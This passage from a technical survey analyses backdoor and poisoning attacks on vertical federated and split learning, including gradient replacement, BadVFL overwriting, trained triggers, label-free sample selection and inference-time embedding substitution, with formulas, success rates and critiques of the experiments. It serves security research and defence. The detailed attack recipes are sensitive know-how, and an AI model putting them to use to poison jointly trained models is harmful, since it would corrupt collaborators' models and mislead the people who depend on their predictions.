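| Copied from an aeroplane that looks a little like a bird | −1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Copied from an aeroplane that looks a little like a dog | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Both copied gradients raise the aeroplane score about as much as a false label would. But if the known aeroplane looks like a bird, the update mainly lowers the bird score, even though the main competing class for the poisoned sample is "dog". This may partly explain why Xuan and colleagues found that the attack's success depends strongly on which target sample the attacker knows.

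The known sample also determines the size of the update. If the model gives that sample a 0.4 probability of being an aeroplane, the amplified aeroplane entry is −6. If the probability is 0.999, the entry is only −0.01, so a very easy target sample soon stops providing a useful gradient. If the dog were actually mislabelled as an aeroplane, the update would shrink once the model classified the triggered dog as one. The copied gradient doesn't depend on the model's prediction for the dog, so it can keep changing the model after the trigger works.

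*Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) classifies gradient replacement as a dirty-label attack because it has the same effect as changing a label. This is true for the attacker's bottom model, but the top model and the other parties' bottom models still learn from the real label, so the attack is weaker than ordinary relabelling.

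### Hiding triggered samples from the top model

As the attacker's bottom model changes, a triggered dog's embedding begins to resemble an aeroplane's. If the attacker sent that embedding during training, a trainable top model could learn to classify it correctly from the label "dog". Liu, Yi and Chen avoid this by having the attacker send random numbers in place of the embeddings of triggered samples during training. The attacker sends the real embeddings only when it uses the backdoor.

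In their experiments, the random numbers had a variance of one millionth, so most were within about 0.002 of zero. The attacker contributed almost nothing on those samples, so the top model had to classify them from the other party's features.

The top model therefore never learns to associate the trigger with the target label. The backdoor works only if the attacker's embedding resembles an aeroplane's strongly enough to outweigh the other parties' embeddings. In the earlier two-party example, where each half moves the log-odds by 3, a typical aeroplane embedding from the attacker would only cancel out the other party's evidence for a dog, so the attacker needs one that moves the log-odds by more than 3. The copied gradient doesn't account for this, because the active party calculated it for a sample whose other half also showed an aeroplane. Xuan and colleagues similarly criticise the method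 for neglecting the other parties' features.

Liu, Yi and Chen tested the attack with two passive parties, one of them malicious, and a separate active party that held the labels. On MNIST, each passive party held half of the rows of every image. The attacker added four white pixels to 600 of the 60,000 training images.

For NUS-WIDE, a collection of photographs with text tags, the attacker held the text features. The trigger was a value of 1 in a particular text feature, which already occurred in 152 of 60,000 training samples. Of these, 125 showed animals and three showed buildings, the target class. None of the 102 test samples with the trigger showed buildings, so correct predictions could not have inflated the success rate.

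With $\gamma$ set to 10, the attack worked on both MNIST and NUS-WIDE when the active party only added up scores. When the active party used a trainable layer of 32 units, the attack failed on MNIST but still worked on NUS-WIDE. This may be because the other party's half of a handwritten digit is often enough to identify it, whereas its general image features may be weaker evidence of what a photograph shows.

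The experiments don't test a simpler attack. An attacker who controls the embeddings at test time could send the known target sample's embedding for any query, without poisoning training. Comparing the two attacks would show how much the copied gradients add.

### Gradient replacement under encryption

The paper by Liu, Zou and colleagues on batch label inference also extends gradient replacement to encrypted training. Homomorphic encryption doesn't stop the attack because it lets a party calculate with numbers it cannot read, so the attacker can still move a gradient from one sample to another or multiply it by 10.

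The attacker pairs each triggered sample with a known target sample and exchanges information between them, instead of storing an old gradient. The paper's description and its algorithm disagree on the direction of the exchange. In the description, the attacker sends the triggered sample's embedding in place of the target sample's. The active party then compares its prediction with the target label, so the returned gradient shows how to make the triggered embedding fit that label. In the algorithm, the attacker sends the target sample's embedding in place of the triggered sample's, where it is paired with the wrong label. If the top model is trainable, only the exchange in the description would train it on the trigger together with the target label.

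Liu, Zou and colleagues gave the attacker ten known target samples, although they say one is enough. They report success rates above 90 per cent in some cases, and found that the main task failed when $\gamma$ was too large. The result is less certain for the CIFAR images, because only 20 test images carried the trigger, so each one changed the success rate by five points. They also simply added the parties' scores, which is the easier setting for this attack.

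In a version with four parties, three passive parties cooperated and each added one pixel of the trigger. This attack was much stronger than the single-party attack, but the attackers also controlled three quarters of the features.

Gradient replacement later became a standard test case. *VFLAIR* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a software library for comparing attacks and defences, includes it as the only targeted backdoor among its 11 attacks.

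### Finding target samples by gradient direction

Xuan and colleagues also assume one known target sample, but the attacker uses it to find other samples in the same class. The attacker takes part honestly until it receives a gradient for the known sample. It then repeats these steps in each batch:

1. It picks five samples at random and replaces its own features for them with those of the known sample.
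2. It calculates the cosine similarity between each returned gradient and the latest gradient for the known sample.
3. It accepts a sample as a member of the target class if the similarity is above 0.6.

The search ends when the attacker has found enough samples or tested all of them.

Gradients from the same class tend to point the same way, especially early in training, and step 1 makes them more alike. In the earlier label-leakage example with a linear top model, two samples from the same class returned gradients with a similarity of only 0.32 late in training, because the model's remaining probability fell on different classes. A threshold of 0.6 would reject that match. If the attacker sends the same features for both samples, its own half no longer contributes to the difference between their gradients. Any remaining difference comes from the other party's half, the label, and changes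 to the model since the attacker last updated the known sample's gradient.

The substitution resembles VILLAIN's swap, but VILLAIN checks whether the swap makes a sample's gradient much longer, so it needs gradients from before and after the swap. Xuan and colleagues need only one new gradient for each sample they test, and they can start in the first pass through the data instead of waiting several passes.

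VILLAIN also trains a classifier to suggest likely target samples, whereas Xuan and colleagues test samples at random. With ten equal classes, nine in ten tests send the active party features from the wrong class. But to find 500 target images on CIFAR-10, the attacker has to test only about 5,000 images if it recognises every target image. Testing five images in each batch of 128 would take fewer than three of the 200 passes through the training data that Xuan and colleagues used to train their image models.

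They report that most of the selected samples belonged to the target class. On CIFAR-10, the errors included some dogs when the target was "cat". Xuan and colleagues say these few errors made little difference to the attack, but an average success rate could hide a weaker effect on dogs. If the attacker selected 450 cats and 50 dogs, the trigger would appear only nine times as often on cats as on dogs, so it would be weaker evidence against "dog" than against the other classes. Dogs would make up one ninth of the test images outside the target class, so a lower success rate on them would barely change the average.

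### Overwriting the attacker's features

Xuan and colleagues replace the attacker's half of each selected sample with the corresponding half of a random sample from the same batch, then add the trigger. Otherwise, the trigger would have to compete with the selected sample's ordinary features.

| Sample | Attacker's half | Other party's half | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected aeroplane, unaltered | aeroplane | aeroplane | aeroplane |
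| Trigger only | aeroplane with trigger | aeroplane | aeroplane |
| Trigger after overwriting | frog with trigger | aeroplane | aeroplane |
| Another overwritten sample | ship with trigger | aeroplane | aeroplane |

The attacker's bottom model now receives images of frogs and ships that carry the trigger, together with gradients calculated from the label "aeroplane". For that part of the network, this is a dirty-label attack. Gradient replacement is meant to create the same situation with a copied gradient, but overwriting produces a new gradient for the triggered features each time. The top model also receives the triggered embeddings with the target label, so it can learn the association too.

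Xuan and colleagues give two reasons why overwriting works. The attacker's ordinary features vary across poisoned samples, so the model has difficulty using them to predict the shared label. The trigger is the same in every poisoned sample, so the model can easily connect it to that label.

A related reason is the size of the model's error. In the two-party example, replacing the attacker's half of an aeroplane with a frog raises the error from 0.0025 to 0.5, because the two halves then cancel out. The sample now pushes the model about 200 times harder to learn something new, and the trigger is there for it to learn. VILLAIN uses a similar increase in error to recognise samples outside the target class, whereas here the attacker deliberately causes the increase on samples inside that class.

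Overwriting still doesn't match the conditions at test time. During training, the other party's half supports the target label, whereas both halves of a test image of a dog count against "aeroplane". If the trigger added 6 to the log-odds, it would bring an overwritten training sample back to the original error of 0.0025, but it would raise a test dog only from −6 to 0, an even chance of being classified as "aeroplane". To work reliably, the trigger has to become stronger than training requires for an ordinary level of confidence.

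### How much overwriting adds

The success rates below come from Xuan and colleagues' experiments with two parties and a linear top model. They poisoned 1 per cent of all training samples and averaged the main results over three randomly chosen known samples for each class. The last two columns use the same selection method and trigger, so comparing them isolates the effect of overwriting better than most comparisons between attacks do.

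| Dataset | Gradient replacement | BadVFL without overwriting | BadVFL with overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44% | 46% | 95% |
| ImageNet | 19% | 44% | 93% |
| Breast tissue images | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| Film reviews | 52% | 63% | 99% |

On CIFAR-10, BadVFL without overwriting is about as effective as gradient replacement, so overwriting accounts for nearly all of BadVFL's advantage. On ImageNet, the rest of the method adds 25 points and overwriting adds another 49.

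The lower results on film reviews may show very little backdoor effect. There are only two classes, so a trigger with no effect could score about 50 per cent if the test included reviews already in the target class. Both attacks do well on breast tissue images, perhaps because the attacker held a whole image instead of half of one. Xuan and colleagues gave each party separate images from the same patient with the same label.

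The attack worked about equally well whether the replacement features came from the same batch or from the whole dataset. On ImageNet, for example, the success rates were 93 and 94 per cent respectively.

Gradient replacement also reduced main-task accuracy more than BadVFL did. On ImageNet, accuracy was 80 per cent without an attack, 79 per cent under BadVFL and 73 per cent under gradient replacement. Xuan and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the random vectors that the attacker sends during training in gradient replacement. In BadVFL the attacker also sends misleading features, but the trigger in the poisoned samples is still a consistent clue to the label.

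Cho and colleagues combined Xuan's trigger and overwriting with VILLAIN's selection method and tested the result. Their attacker was one of four parties, and the top model had three layers. As in their test of VILLAIN, the attacker who knew all the labels also poisoned five times as many samples and started earlier than the one who had to infer them.

| Dataset | Inferred labels, 10% budget | Known labels, 50% budget |
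|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31% | 98% |
| CINIC-10 | 21% | 99% |
| Imagenette | 61% | 92% |
| NUS-WIDE | 73% | 100% |
| Bank marketing records | 27% | 92% |

Poor selection probably doesn't explain the low result on CIFAR-10, since VILLAIN's embedding-space trigger succeeded 87 per cent of the time with the same selection method and budget. Overwriting therefore doesn't guarantee a strong attack when the attacker controls only a quarter of the features. The right-hand column shows that the same kind of trigger can work in this setting when the attacker has better labels, more poison and an earlier start.

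### When more poison makes the attack weaker

Xuan and colleagues found that their attack on ImageNet became less successful when they poisoned more than 3 per cent of all training samples. They argue that overwriting puts more wrong features into training, so the top model learns to rely on the features that remain correct.

As in Naseri and colleagues' attack, the top model can reduce its error on a poisoned sample by learning the trigger or by relying more on the other party's half. Relying more on the other party's half weakens the backdoor. As the attacker overwrites more samples, its ordinary features predict the target class less reliably.

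The poison rate understates how much of the target class is overwritten. With ten equal classes, 3 per cent of all samples is 30 per cent of the target class. At 10 per cent, the attacker would have overwritten the whole class, leaving no aeroplane in the training data with both halves intact.

Selection errors could also contribute. An attacker that needs more samples may have to accept some whose labels it is less sure of, and every mistake puts the trigger on a sample with the wrong label. Testing different poison rates with known labels would help separate the two explanations.

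Cho and colleagues' results suggest that a high poison rate doesn't always ruin the attack. Their attack succeeded 92 per cent of the time on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a poison budget of 50 per cent. That budget appears to be a share of the target class, so it would be about 5 per cent of all samples. Their attacker knew the labels, which fits the idea that selection errors matter, but the number of parties and the networks were also different.

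Naseri and colleagues found that success kept rising as they poisoned up to half of the target class. Their attack also gives target samples features from another class, but always from the one source class whose samples the attacker later wants misclassified. So 3 per cent isn't a general limit for backdoors in vertical learning. The drop above it was found for one attack on one dataset.

### Trigger position and deeper top models

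Xuan and colleagues compared triggers placed in the upper left, centre and lower right of images. The central trigger was clearly the most effective. They explain that the middle of an image contributes more to its classification, and that a trigger there also covers some of the original features. An attacker may therefore get much of the benefit of Naseri and colleagues' saliency map by placing the trigger in the centre, although neither paper compares the two methods directly.

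The best position for the trigger depends on the type of data and network. In film reviews, a trigger word at the beginning or end worked slightly better than one in the middle. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the recurrent network they used, which processes a review one word at a time. In their main experiments, they put the word in the middle and still reached 99 per cent success. On ImageNet, the size of the trigger made little difference.

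Deeper top models weakened BadVFL on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to worse selection, but they measured the success of the whole attack as they added one to three hidden layers, so a deeper top model might also have made the trigger harder to learn. VILLAIN's test of gradient length, however, stayed accurate on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer top model.

When Zhao and colleagues retested Xuan's BadVFL with a two-layer top model, it scored 57 per cent on CIFAR-10 and between 7 and 99 per cent on the other datasets. They also changed the optimiser and trained for 50 epochs instead of 200, so the extra layer may explain only part of the drop on CIFAR-10.

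## Attacks with very few labels, no labels or no trigger

In VILLAIN and both BadVFL attacks, the attacker must work out which samples belong to the target class before poisoning hundreds of them. Several other attacks need much less label knowledge. In some, the attacker poisons only the few samples whose labels it already knows and compensates with a better trigger. In others, it groups samples by class without knowing what any class means. The attacker can also leave the training data unchanged and use labels only to decide what to send once the model is deployed.

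### One vector in place of the embedding

*Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack by a dishonest client training a model with a host that holds the labels. The client knows a very small number of target-class samples. During training it replaces its embeddings for those samples with one constructed vector. Later it sends the same vector for any sample it wants the model to misclassify. The attack succeeded up to 94 per cent of the time on four datasets, with a negligible effect on main-task accuracy.

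Zhao and colleagues call this attack BackSplitVFL. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) call it BASL in *Is the Trigger Essential?* They describe the attacker building the vector by first finding the centre of a group of similar embeddings with mean shift, an algorithm that moves step by step towards where points are densest. The attacker then multiplies the centre by a scaling factor to give it more influence on the model.

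A vector built this way may work without any poisoning. In the earlier two-party example, each half of an image moves the log-odds by 3 towards its own class. The table shows the effect of three possible vectors before the model has trained on any of them.

| Vector's contribution to the log-odds of "aeroplane" | Error on a poisoned aeroplane | Chance that a dog is classified as an aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
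| 0, an unfamiliar vector | 0.047 | 5% |
| 3, a typical aeroplane embedding | 0.0025 | 50% |
| 6, an aeroplane embedding scaled up by two | 0.0001 | 95% |

An unfamiliar vector has no effect at first, but its error is about 19 times as large as an ordinary aeroplane's, so training pushes the model to learn it. The scaled vector already works, so the model has almost nothing to learn from it. Measuring how much of the 94 per cent comes from poisoning would require sending the same vector to a clean model.

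He and colleagues report that the attack resists various anomaly detection methods, but Zhao and colleagues could easily detect it by flagging every embedding above the 99th percentile in size. The attacker keeps the vector no larger than the largest clean embedding, yet a vector near that limit is still very unusual.

### Training the trigger on known samples

A known target-class sample can also help the attacker design the trigger. Its true label is the target label, so when the attacker adds a trigger to it, the returned gradient shows how to change the embedding to make the target label more likely. The attacker can backpropagate that gradient through its bottom model to update the trigger. The attacker therefore gets the gradient of the backdoor loss without seeing the loss or changing a label.

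*A Practical Clean-Label Backdoor Attack with Limited Information in Vertical Federated Learning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a trained trigger in an attack called TECB, for "target-efficient clean backdoor". It has two phases:

1. In *clean backdoor poisoning*, the attacker trains the trigger and poisons the model while joint training is under way.
2. In *target gradient alignment*, it fine-tunes the poisoned model so that the trigger works better in tasks with many classes.

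Liu, Lou and colleagues describe the second phase as a form of gradient replacement, the technique that Liu, Yi and Chen used to train a bottom model as if a sample had the target label. They say this phase corrects for a difference between training and use. As with overwriting, the difference is that the other parties' features support the target label only during training.

The attack succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, with "0.1% of target labels known". The 0.1 per cent is presumably a share of the whole training set, because 0.1 per cent of a CIFAR-100 class would be half an image. The attacker would then know the labels of 50 images on either CIFAR dataset, which is 1 per cent of the target class on CIFAR-10 and 10 per cent on CIFAR-100.

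Even 50 images is very few for a clean-label attack. Turner and colleagues mostly failed with 1,250 unaltered images, but their attacker could only supply training data. The TECB attacker also controls part of the model and receives gradients, which let it improve the trigger.

### Four known nodes in a graph

Several of the same researchers developed BVG, an attack on graph data, in *Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A graph neural network classifies a node, such as a bank customer, using the attributes of that node and the nodes connected to it. In the vertical version, every party knows all the nodes, but each holds different attributes and connections.

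The attacker knows four target-class nodes. It adds one pattern to the attributes of each known node, another to those of its immediate neighbours, and so on outwards. The patterns together form the trigger $\delta$, which the attacker improves in each round of training:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L})\big)$$

$\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the trigger, and the minus sign moves the trigger to make the target label more likely. $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry, so every step has size $\alpha$ even when the gradient is tiny. This matters because the gradients of target-class samples shrink as the model learns to classify them. $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps the trigger within a size limit $\epsilon$.

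A backdoor based on so few samples can work in one epoch and fail in the next. The attacker would like to keep the good versions, but it can't see the model's predictions during training. It therefore measures how similar the embeddings of its $n$ triggered nodes are:

$$E = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \cos(H_i, H_j)$$

If $E$ is above a threshold, the attacker keeps the latest trigger and bottom model. Otherwise it goes back to those from the previous epoch. This test is rough because, with four nodes, comparing each node with itself adds 0.25 to $E$ whatever the trigger does. The nodes also belong to the same class, so their embeddings should be fairly similar even if the trigger is useless.

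Yang and colleagues tested the attack with two parties on three datasets, using three kinds of graph network on each. The table gives the lowest and highest average success rates over these nine combinations. Yang and colleagues made their own graph versions of VILLAIN and TECB.

| Attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| BVG | 99–100% |
| VILLAIN, adapted | 87–99% |
| Trigger pattern on the attributes of known nodes | 66–99% |
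| TECB, adapted | 12–90% |

BVG's main advantage is consistency, since the simple pattern and VILLAIN sometimes did nearly as well. The comparison doesn't show whether the improvement comes from training the trigger, spreading it over neighbouring nodes or going back to earlier versions. Attack success fell slightly as the number of parties rose from two to four.

TECB's results are surprisingly poor, given that it reached 97 per cent on images. The researchers know the method well, so a careless adaptation seems unlikely. A trigger trained on four nodes may be less reliable than one trained on 50 images, or the method may suit images better.

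Yang and colleagues argue that an attacker could buy a few labelled samples. One to four nodes were enough in their experiments, so they would cost little if they were for sale. For a loan model, the attacker could perhaps have its own staff apply as customers and see whose applications the bank approves.

### Using class imbalance instead of labels

An attacker may need no labelled samples if there are only two classes and one is much more common. In *Universal Adversarial Backdoor Attacks to Fool Vertical Federated Learning in Cloud-Edge Collaboration*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2023) study this case with credit records. Their attacker uses the imbalance to pick a few samples that are probably outside the target class.

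Finding records outside the target class is easy if that class is rare. When only 1 per cent of records belong to it, a record picked at random has a 99 per cent chance of being outside it. If the target class is the common one, the attacker could look for unusually large gradients early in training, which tend to come from records in the rare class.

The attacker then trains its trigger to increase the loss on the chosen samples, whereas TECB and BVG reduce the loss on target-class samples. With two classes, moving a prediction away from its true label always moves it towards the other label. The method doesn't extend easily to ten classes, because a model that stops classifying an image as a dog might classify it as a cat instead of an aeroplane.

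Chen, Du and colleagues write that the attacker injects the trigger into the entire training data at certain points in training. If they mean this literally, the trigger would be equally common in both classes, and its log-odds gain under the earlier formula would be zero. Its effect would then have to come mainly from its design, making it a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that pushes many different inputs towards the same wrong answer.

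The attack's success rate exceeded 90 per cent in various tests and reached 100 per cent in some. But according to Yang and colleagues, a later version uses 500 labelled target-class samples.

### Grouping samples by their gradients

*Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents LFBA, an attack that is also designed to work without labels but is not limited to two unbalanced classes. The attacker chooses which samples to poison using the gradients it receives for its embeddings. Samples of the same class tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can group them without knowing their label.

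How well this works depends on the model and perhaps on the timing. Zhao and colleagues found that gradients form clear groups only early in training, but Liu, Xu and colleagues found that a gradient-based attack was about as accurate early in training as after it finished. Neither result shows when an LFBA attacker should collect its samples, because the networks and methods differ.

LFBA also addresses the trigger's competition with ordinary features, which Shen and colleagues say leaves the trigger under-fitted, or poorly learned.

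Suppose the trigger and the ordinary features of a class are equally strong inputs, and the attacker has put the trigger on 10 per cent of the class. Every sample in the class strengthens the model's response to the ordinary features, but only one in ten strengthens its response to the trigger. When the ordinary features contribute 6 to the log-odds, the trigger contributes at most about 0.6. The model's error is then only 0.0025, so learning has almost stopped. Adding the trigger to a picture of a dog whose log-odds of "aeroplane" are −6 would raise them to −5.4, far too little to change the prediction.

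Shen and colleagues' solution is to "selectively" switch poison samples to make their features harder for the model to learn. A passive party controls only its own features, so this probably means that the attacker replaces its features for some poisoned sample IDs with its features from other samples. Exchanging the features of two aeroplanes would not disrupt much, so the replacements presumably come from outside the group. If so, switching works the same way as Xuan and colleagues' overwriting.

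Switching only some of the samples should limit the damage to the main task, and Shen and colleagues report that accuracy on clean data held up.

### Whether LFBA is really label-free

Shen and colleagues say their attack needs no additional information about task labels, but Zhao and colleagues list it among the attacks that need target-class labels. Elsewhere in the same paper, Zhao and colleagues describe it as an attack that doesn't assume perfectly labelled samples.

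The two descriptions are compatible if planting a backdoor and choosing its target are separate problems. Gradients can help an attacker gather samples of one class, and a trigger on those samples can become tied to their label. But the attacker can't learn from the gradients what the label means. If it wants a particular answer, such as "approve the loan", it still has to find out which group of samples has that label.

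The same is true of attacks that start from one known sample. An attacker using VILLAIN could start from any sample, and its swaps would find others of the same class. The known label only ensures that the class is the one the attacker wants. So LFBA doesn't let the attacker choose the target class, as the other attacks do, and it isn't clear that it needs less information than they do to plant a backdoor in some unknown class.

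How much that control matters depends on the task. If 1 per cent of records are fraud, a random starting point almost always leads to the legitimate class, which is what a fraudster wants. An attacker who wants honest customers flagged as fraudsters would nearly always get the wrong class.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could plant a different trigger for each group, then use the triggers after deployment and watch the responses to learn what each group means. That requires some feedback from the system. A wearable maker might get this feedback by having an accomplice apply for insurance, but this would be slow with many classes.

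### Sending a chosen embedding to a clean model

Liu, Lou and colleagues attack without poisoning. They point out that participants in horizontal federated learning use the finished model separately, so an attacker has to build the attack into the model. A passive party in vertical learning can instead change its embedding at each prediction.

Their attacker trains honestly and keeps a record of its embeddings. It knows one labelled sample from each class. Once the model is in service, the attack works as follows:

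1. The attacker sorts its recorded embeddings into groups, using the labelled samples to decide which group belongs to which class.
2. It averages the embeddings in the target-class group to find their centre, $\bar e_t$.
3. It enlarges the centre and adds random noise to get the embedding it will send, $\tilde e = \eta\,\bar e_t + \text{noise}$.
4. When a sample it wants misclassified comes up, it sends $\tilde e$ in place of the real embedding.

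The noise varies the embeddings so that the active party doesn't keep receiving the same one, and it also raised the success rate. The best results came from noise with a mean of zero and half the standard deviation of normal embeddings.

The factor $\eta$ makes up for the other parties' influence. Suppose each of four parties moves the log-odds by 1.5 towards the class its features suggest. For a dog, the three honest parties contribute −4.5 to the log-odds of "aeroplane", and an ordinary aeroplane embedding from the attacker adds only 1.5. So $\eta$ must be more than 3, the number of honest parties per attacker. In the experiments, success generally levelled off just beyond that ratio and usually fell sharply beyond twice that.

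The attacker can target every sample or only those that seem to belong to one source class. Liu, Lou and colleagues call these dirty-label and clean-label attacks, although neither poisons the training data.

### What the labels are worth without poisoning

The main experiments used four passive parties, or three for Criteo, with one attacker. The last column gives the best result among VILLAIN, Naseri's BadVFL and the constructed-vector attack, from runs by Liu, Lou and colleagues.

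| Dataset | Labels inferred correctly | Success without a trigger | Best success with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 55% | 94% | 2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51% | 86% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21% | 85% | 9% |
| CINIC-10 | 21% | 89% | 5% |
| Criteo | 65% | 100% | 100% |

We can learn little from the Criteo result. In the runs with trigger attacks, the model correctly classified more than 99 per cent of target-class training records, but its overall test accuracy was only about 78 per cent. There are only two classes, so most of its mistakes were probably records from the other class that it already gave the target label.

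On the image datasets, the trigger attacks did far worse than in their original papers, where VILLAIN had reached 99 per cent with four parties on CIFAR-10. In this comparison, every attack inferred about 21 per cent of CIFAR-10 labels correctly, so they all seem to have used similar label inference instead of VILLAIN's swapping. If selection precision was also about 21 per cent, the trigger's ideal log-odds gain was only 0.9. The comparison therefore mostly tests what an attacker can do with poor labels.

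Poor labels do less harm when the attacker only averages embeddings, because errors can partly cancel out. Let $m$ be the average embedding over all samples and $\mu_t$ the average for the target class. If the classes are equally common, a share $q$ of the group is correct and the errors are spread evenly, then the group's centre satisfies

$$\bar e_t - m = \frac{q-r}{1-r}\,(\mu_t - m)$$

where $r$ is the target class's share of all samples. With ten classes and $q = 0.21$, the centre lies 12 per cent of the way from the overall average to the true target-class average. The direction is right even though four out of five labels are wrong.

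But 12 per cent is a short distance. Even enlarged three or four times, it would give the attacker less influence than one honest party, so averaging alone doesn't explain a success rate of 85 per cent. The errors may have been uneven, with a much lower error rate in the target-class group than in the others. A simpler attack would skip the grouping and send an enlarged copy of the one target-class embedding the attacker knows. Comparing the two attacks would show whether label inference makes the attack more effective.

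More labelled data made only a limited difference, and the quality of the attacker's bottom model seems to matter more. On CIFAR-10, adding one layer to that model raised the attack's success rate from 85 to almost 100 per cent, although an attacker who adds a layer without permission is no longer training honestly.

The attack also held up better than VILLAIN as the number of parties grew. On MNIST, its success rate fell from 97 per cent with two passive parties to 71 per cent with 28, and on CINIC-10 from 94 per cent with two to 54 per cent with 32. But small differences shouldn't carry much weight, because Liu, Lou and colleagues give average success rates of 72, 89 and 92 per cent in different experiments for what appears to be the same CINIC-10 set-up.

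The enlarged embedding also makes the attack easier to block. When the active party rejected embeddings longer than any their sender had sent late in training, the attack's success rate fell to almost zero on MNIST and to 36 per cent on CIFAR-10. It was still 63 per cent on CINIC-10, where normal embeddings vary more.

### Is it a backdoor?

A backdoor usually means something an attacker implants during training, and both Zhao and colleagues and Liu, Xu and colleagues define it that way. *VTarbel* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes backdoors from inference-phase adversarial attacks, in which the attacker changes only the inputs to a finished model. The attack by Liu, Lou and colleagues leaves the model unchanged, so it is an inference-phase attack.

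Liu, Lou and colleagues call the attack a backdoor because it lets the attacker produce the target label on demand while the model otherwise behaves normally. Unlike an ordinary backdoor, it leaves nothing in the model for a defender to remove. They tested one defence that prunes suspicious neurons from the top model and another that finds and unlearns poisoned samples, and for this reason the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 84 per cent under both.

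Tan and colleagues go further and give their attacker no labelled samples, only the number of classes and the predictions that the active party returns. The attacker first behaves honestly on a small, varied set of queries and treats the predicted labels as true labels. It uses them to train substitutes for the joint model and for the active party's anomaly detector. It then alters its remaining inputs until the substitute model predicts the target label and the substitute detector accepts them.

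With one image network, this attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time, while the best of four earlier attacks reached 50 per cent. Hiding the training labels may therefore not be enough if the active party returns its predictions, because the attacker can collect labels from the finished model.

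## Split learning when the attacker is a client with labels or the server

The attackers discussed so far held features but no labels. In U-shaped split learning, a client holds whole samples and their labels, so it can relabel its triggered samples and doesn't need to search for the target class. In plain split learning, the server usually has the labels but can't see the raw data or the client's part of the model, so it has no training images to add a trigger to.

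### A client that can change its labels

A client that holds the labels can use an ordinary dirty-label attack, which avoids most of a passive party's problems. The client gives every triggered sample the target label, so $q$ is 1 whatever the images show. The ordinary features don't match the false label, so the model's error stays large until it learns the trigger. No other party supplies features for the same sample, so the model gets the same kind of input from a triggered dog image in training and at test time.

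*ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence by training an image network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, two of them malicious. By default, the malicious clients poison 75 per cent of their data. If all clients hold equal amounts, 15 per cent of all training samples carry the trigger, which is above the 10 per cent limit for a clean-label attacker with ten equal classes. The defence kept the attack success rate below 6 per cent, so that figure doesn't measure how well the attack works without the defence.

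A client can also make its trigger easier to learn. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the client trains an auxiliary network to tell triggered embeddings from clean ones. The client uses this network to train its own layers to put triggered samples in a separate region of the embedding space.

### Whether the backdoor survives the next client

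In this arrangement the clients train one after another. Each receives the first and last layers from the previous client, trains them with the server's middle layers, and passes them on. The client after a malicious one therefore starts from everything the attacker has changed, but it then trains the same weights on clean data. In horizontal federated learning, a server typically averages the clients' updates instead, so one client in ten contributes about a tenth of each new model.

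Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023), in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, call this the "cancellation effect" and consider it the main challenge for a malicious client, though they did not test a client-side attack. The honest clients' samples don't contain the trigger, so they don't directly contradict the backdoor. It fades only as a side effect, when clean training changes weights it depends on.

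Suppose the trigger adds 8 to the log-odds of the target label just after a malicious client's turn, and each honest client's turn preserves 80 per cent of that effect. The last column is for a test image whose ordinary features give the target label log-odds of −4.

| Honest turns since the last malicious one | Log-odds from the trigger | Chance of the target label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 98% |
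| 4 | 3.3 | 33% |
| 8 | 1.3 | 7% |

When two of ten clients are malicious, at most four honest clients train between malicious turns if the two are evenly spaced, but eight train in a row if the two go back to back. The same attack could therefore look strong or weak depending on which client trained last.

Measurements of how much backdoors fade are hard to find. The closest is from Tajalli and colleagues, who planted a backdoor from the server. It succeeded 100 per cent of the time on handwritten digits, but 57 per cent after they retrained only the last layer on clean digits.

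There is also some evidence that sequential updates give a malicious client more influence than averaging does. The evidence comes from label flipping, which changes labels without adding a trigger. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two hybrids of split and federated learning, in which the hybrid whose server updates its layers after each client was much less robust than the one whose server averages over all clients. Shabbir and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 results in which label flipping reduced class recall, the share of a class that the model recognises, by 12.6 per cent when a tenth of clients were malicious and by up to 47.3 per cent when half were.

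### A server with labels but no images

In plain split learning, a malicious server can change labels and send any gradient, but it can't add a trigger, such as a white square, to an image it never receives. It may also have less reason to plant a backdoor, because it can return false predictions if it computes all of them. A backdoor is more useful if someone else will run the finished model, or if an accomplice will choose which inputs to misclassify.

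Tajalli and colleagues assumed that the server knows the design of the client's network and has its own images from the same source as the clients'. They used a large trigger, an 8-by-8 square of random pixels, and tried two attacks.

In the *surrogate client* attack, the server runs an imitation client on its own images, half of them poisoned. It combines the honest client's loss with the surrogate's:

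$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{honest}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{surrogate}}$$

A small $\alpha$ gives the backdoor more weight. At $\alpha = 0.04$, the surrogate's loss counts 24 times as much as the honest client's.

However, the surrogate's loss doesn't depend on the honest client's embedding $h$. If the server computes gradients in the usual way, the honest client receives only $\alpha\,\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{honest}}/\partial h$, a scaled-down ordinary gradient. The poisoned images can affect the honest client's layers only indirectly, by changing the server's layers.

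The *autoencoder* attack alters the honest client's embeddings instead:

1. The server trains two complete copies of the model on its own images, one clean and one with a backdoor.
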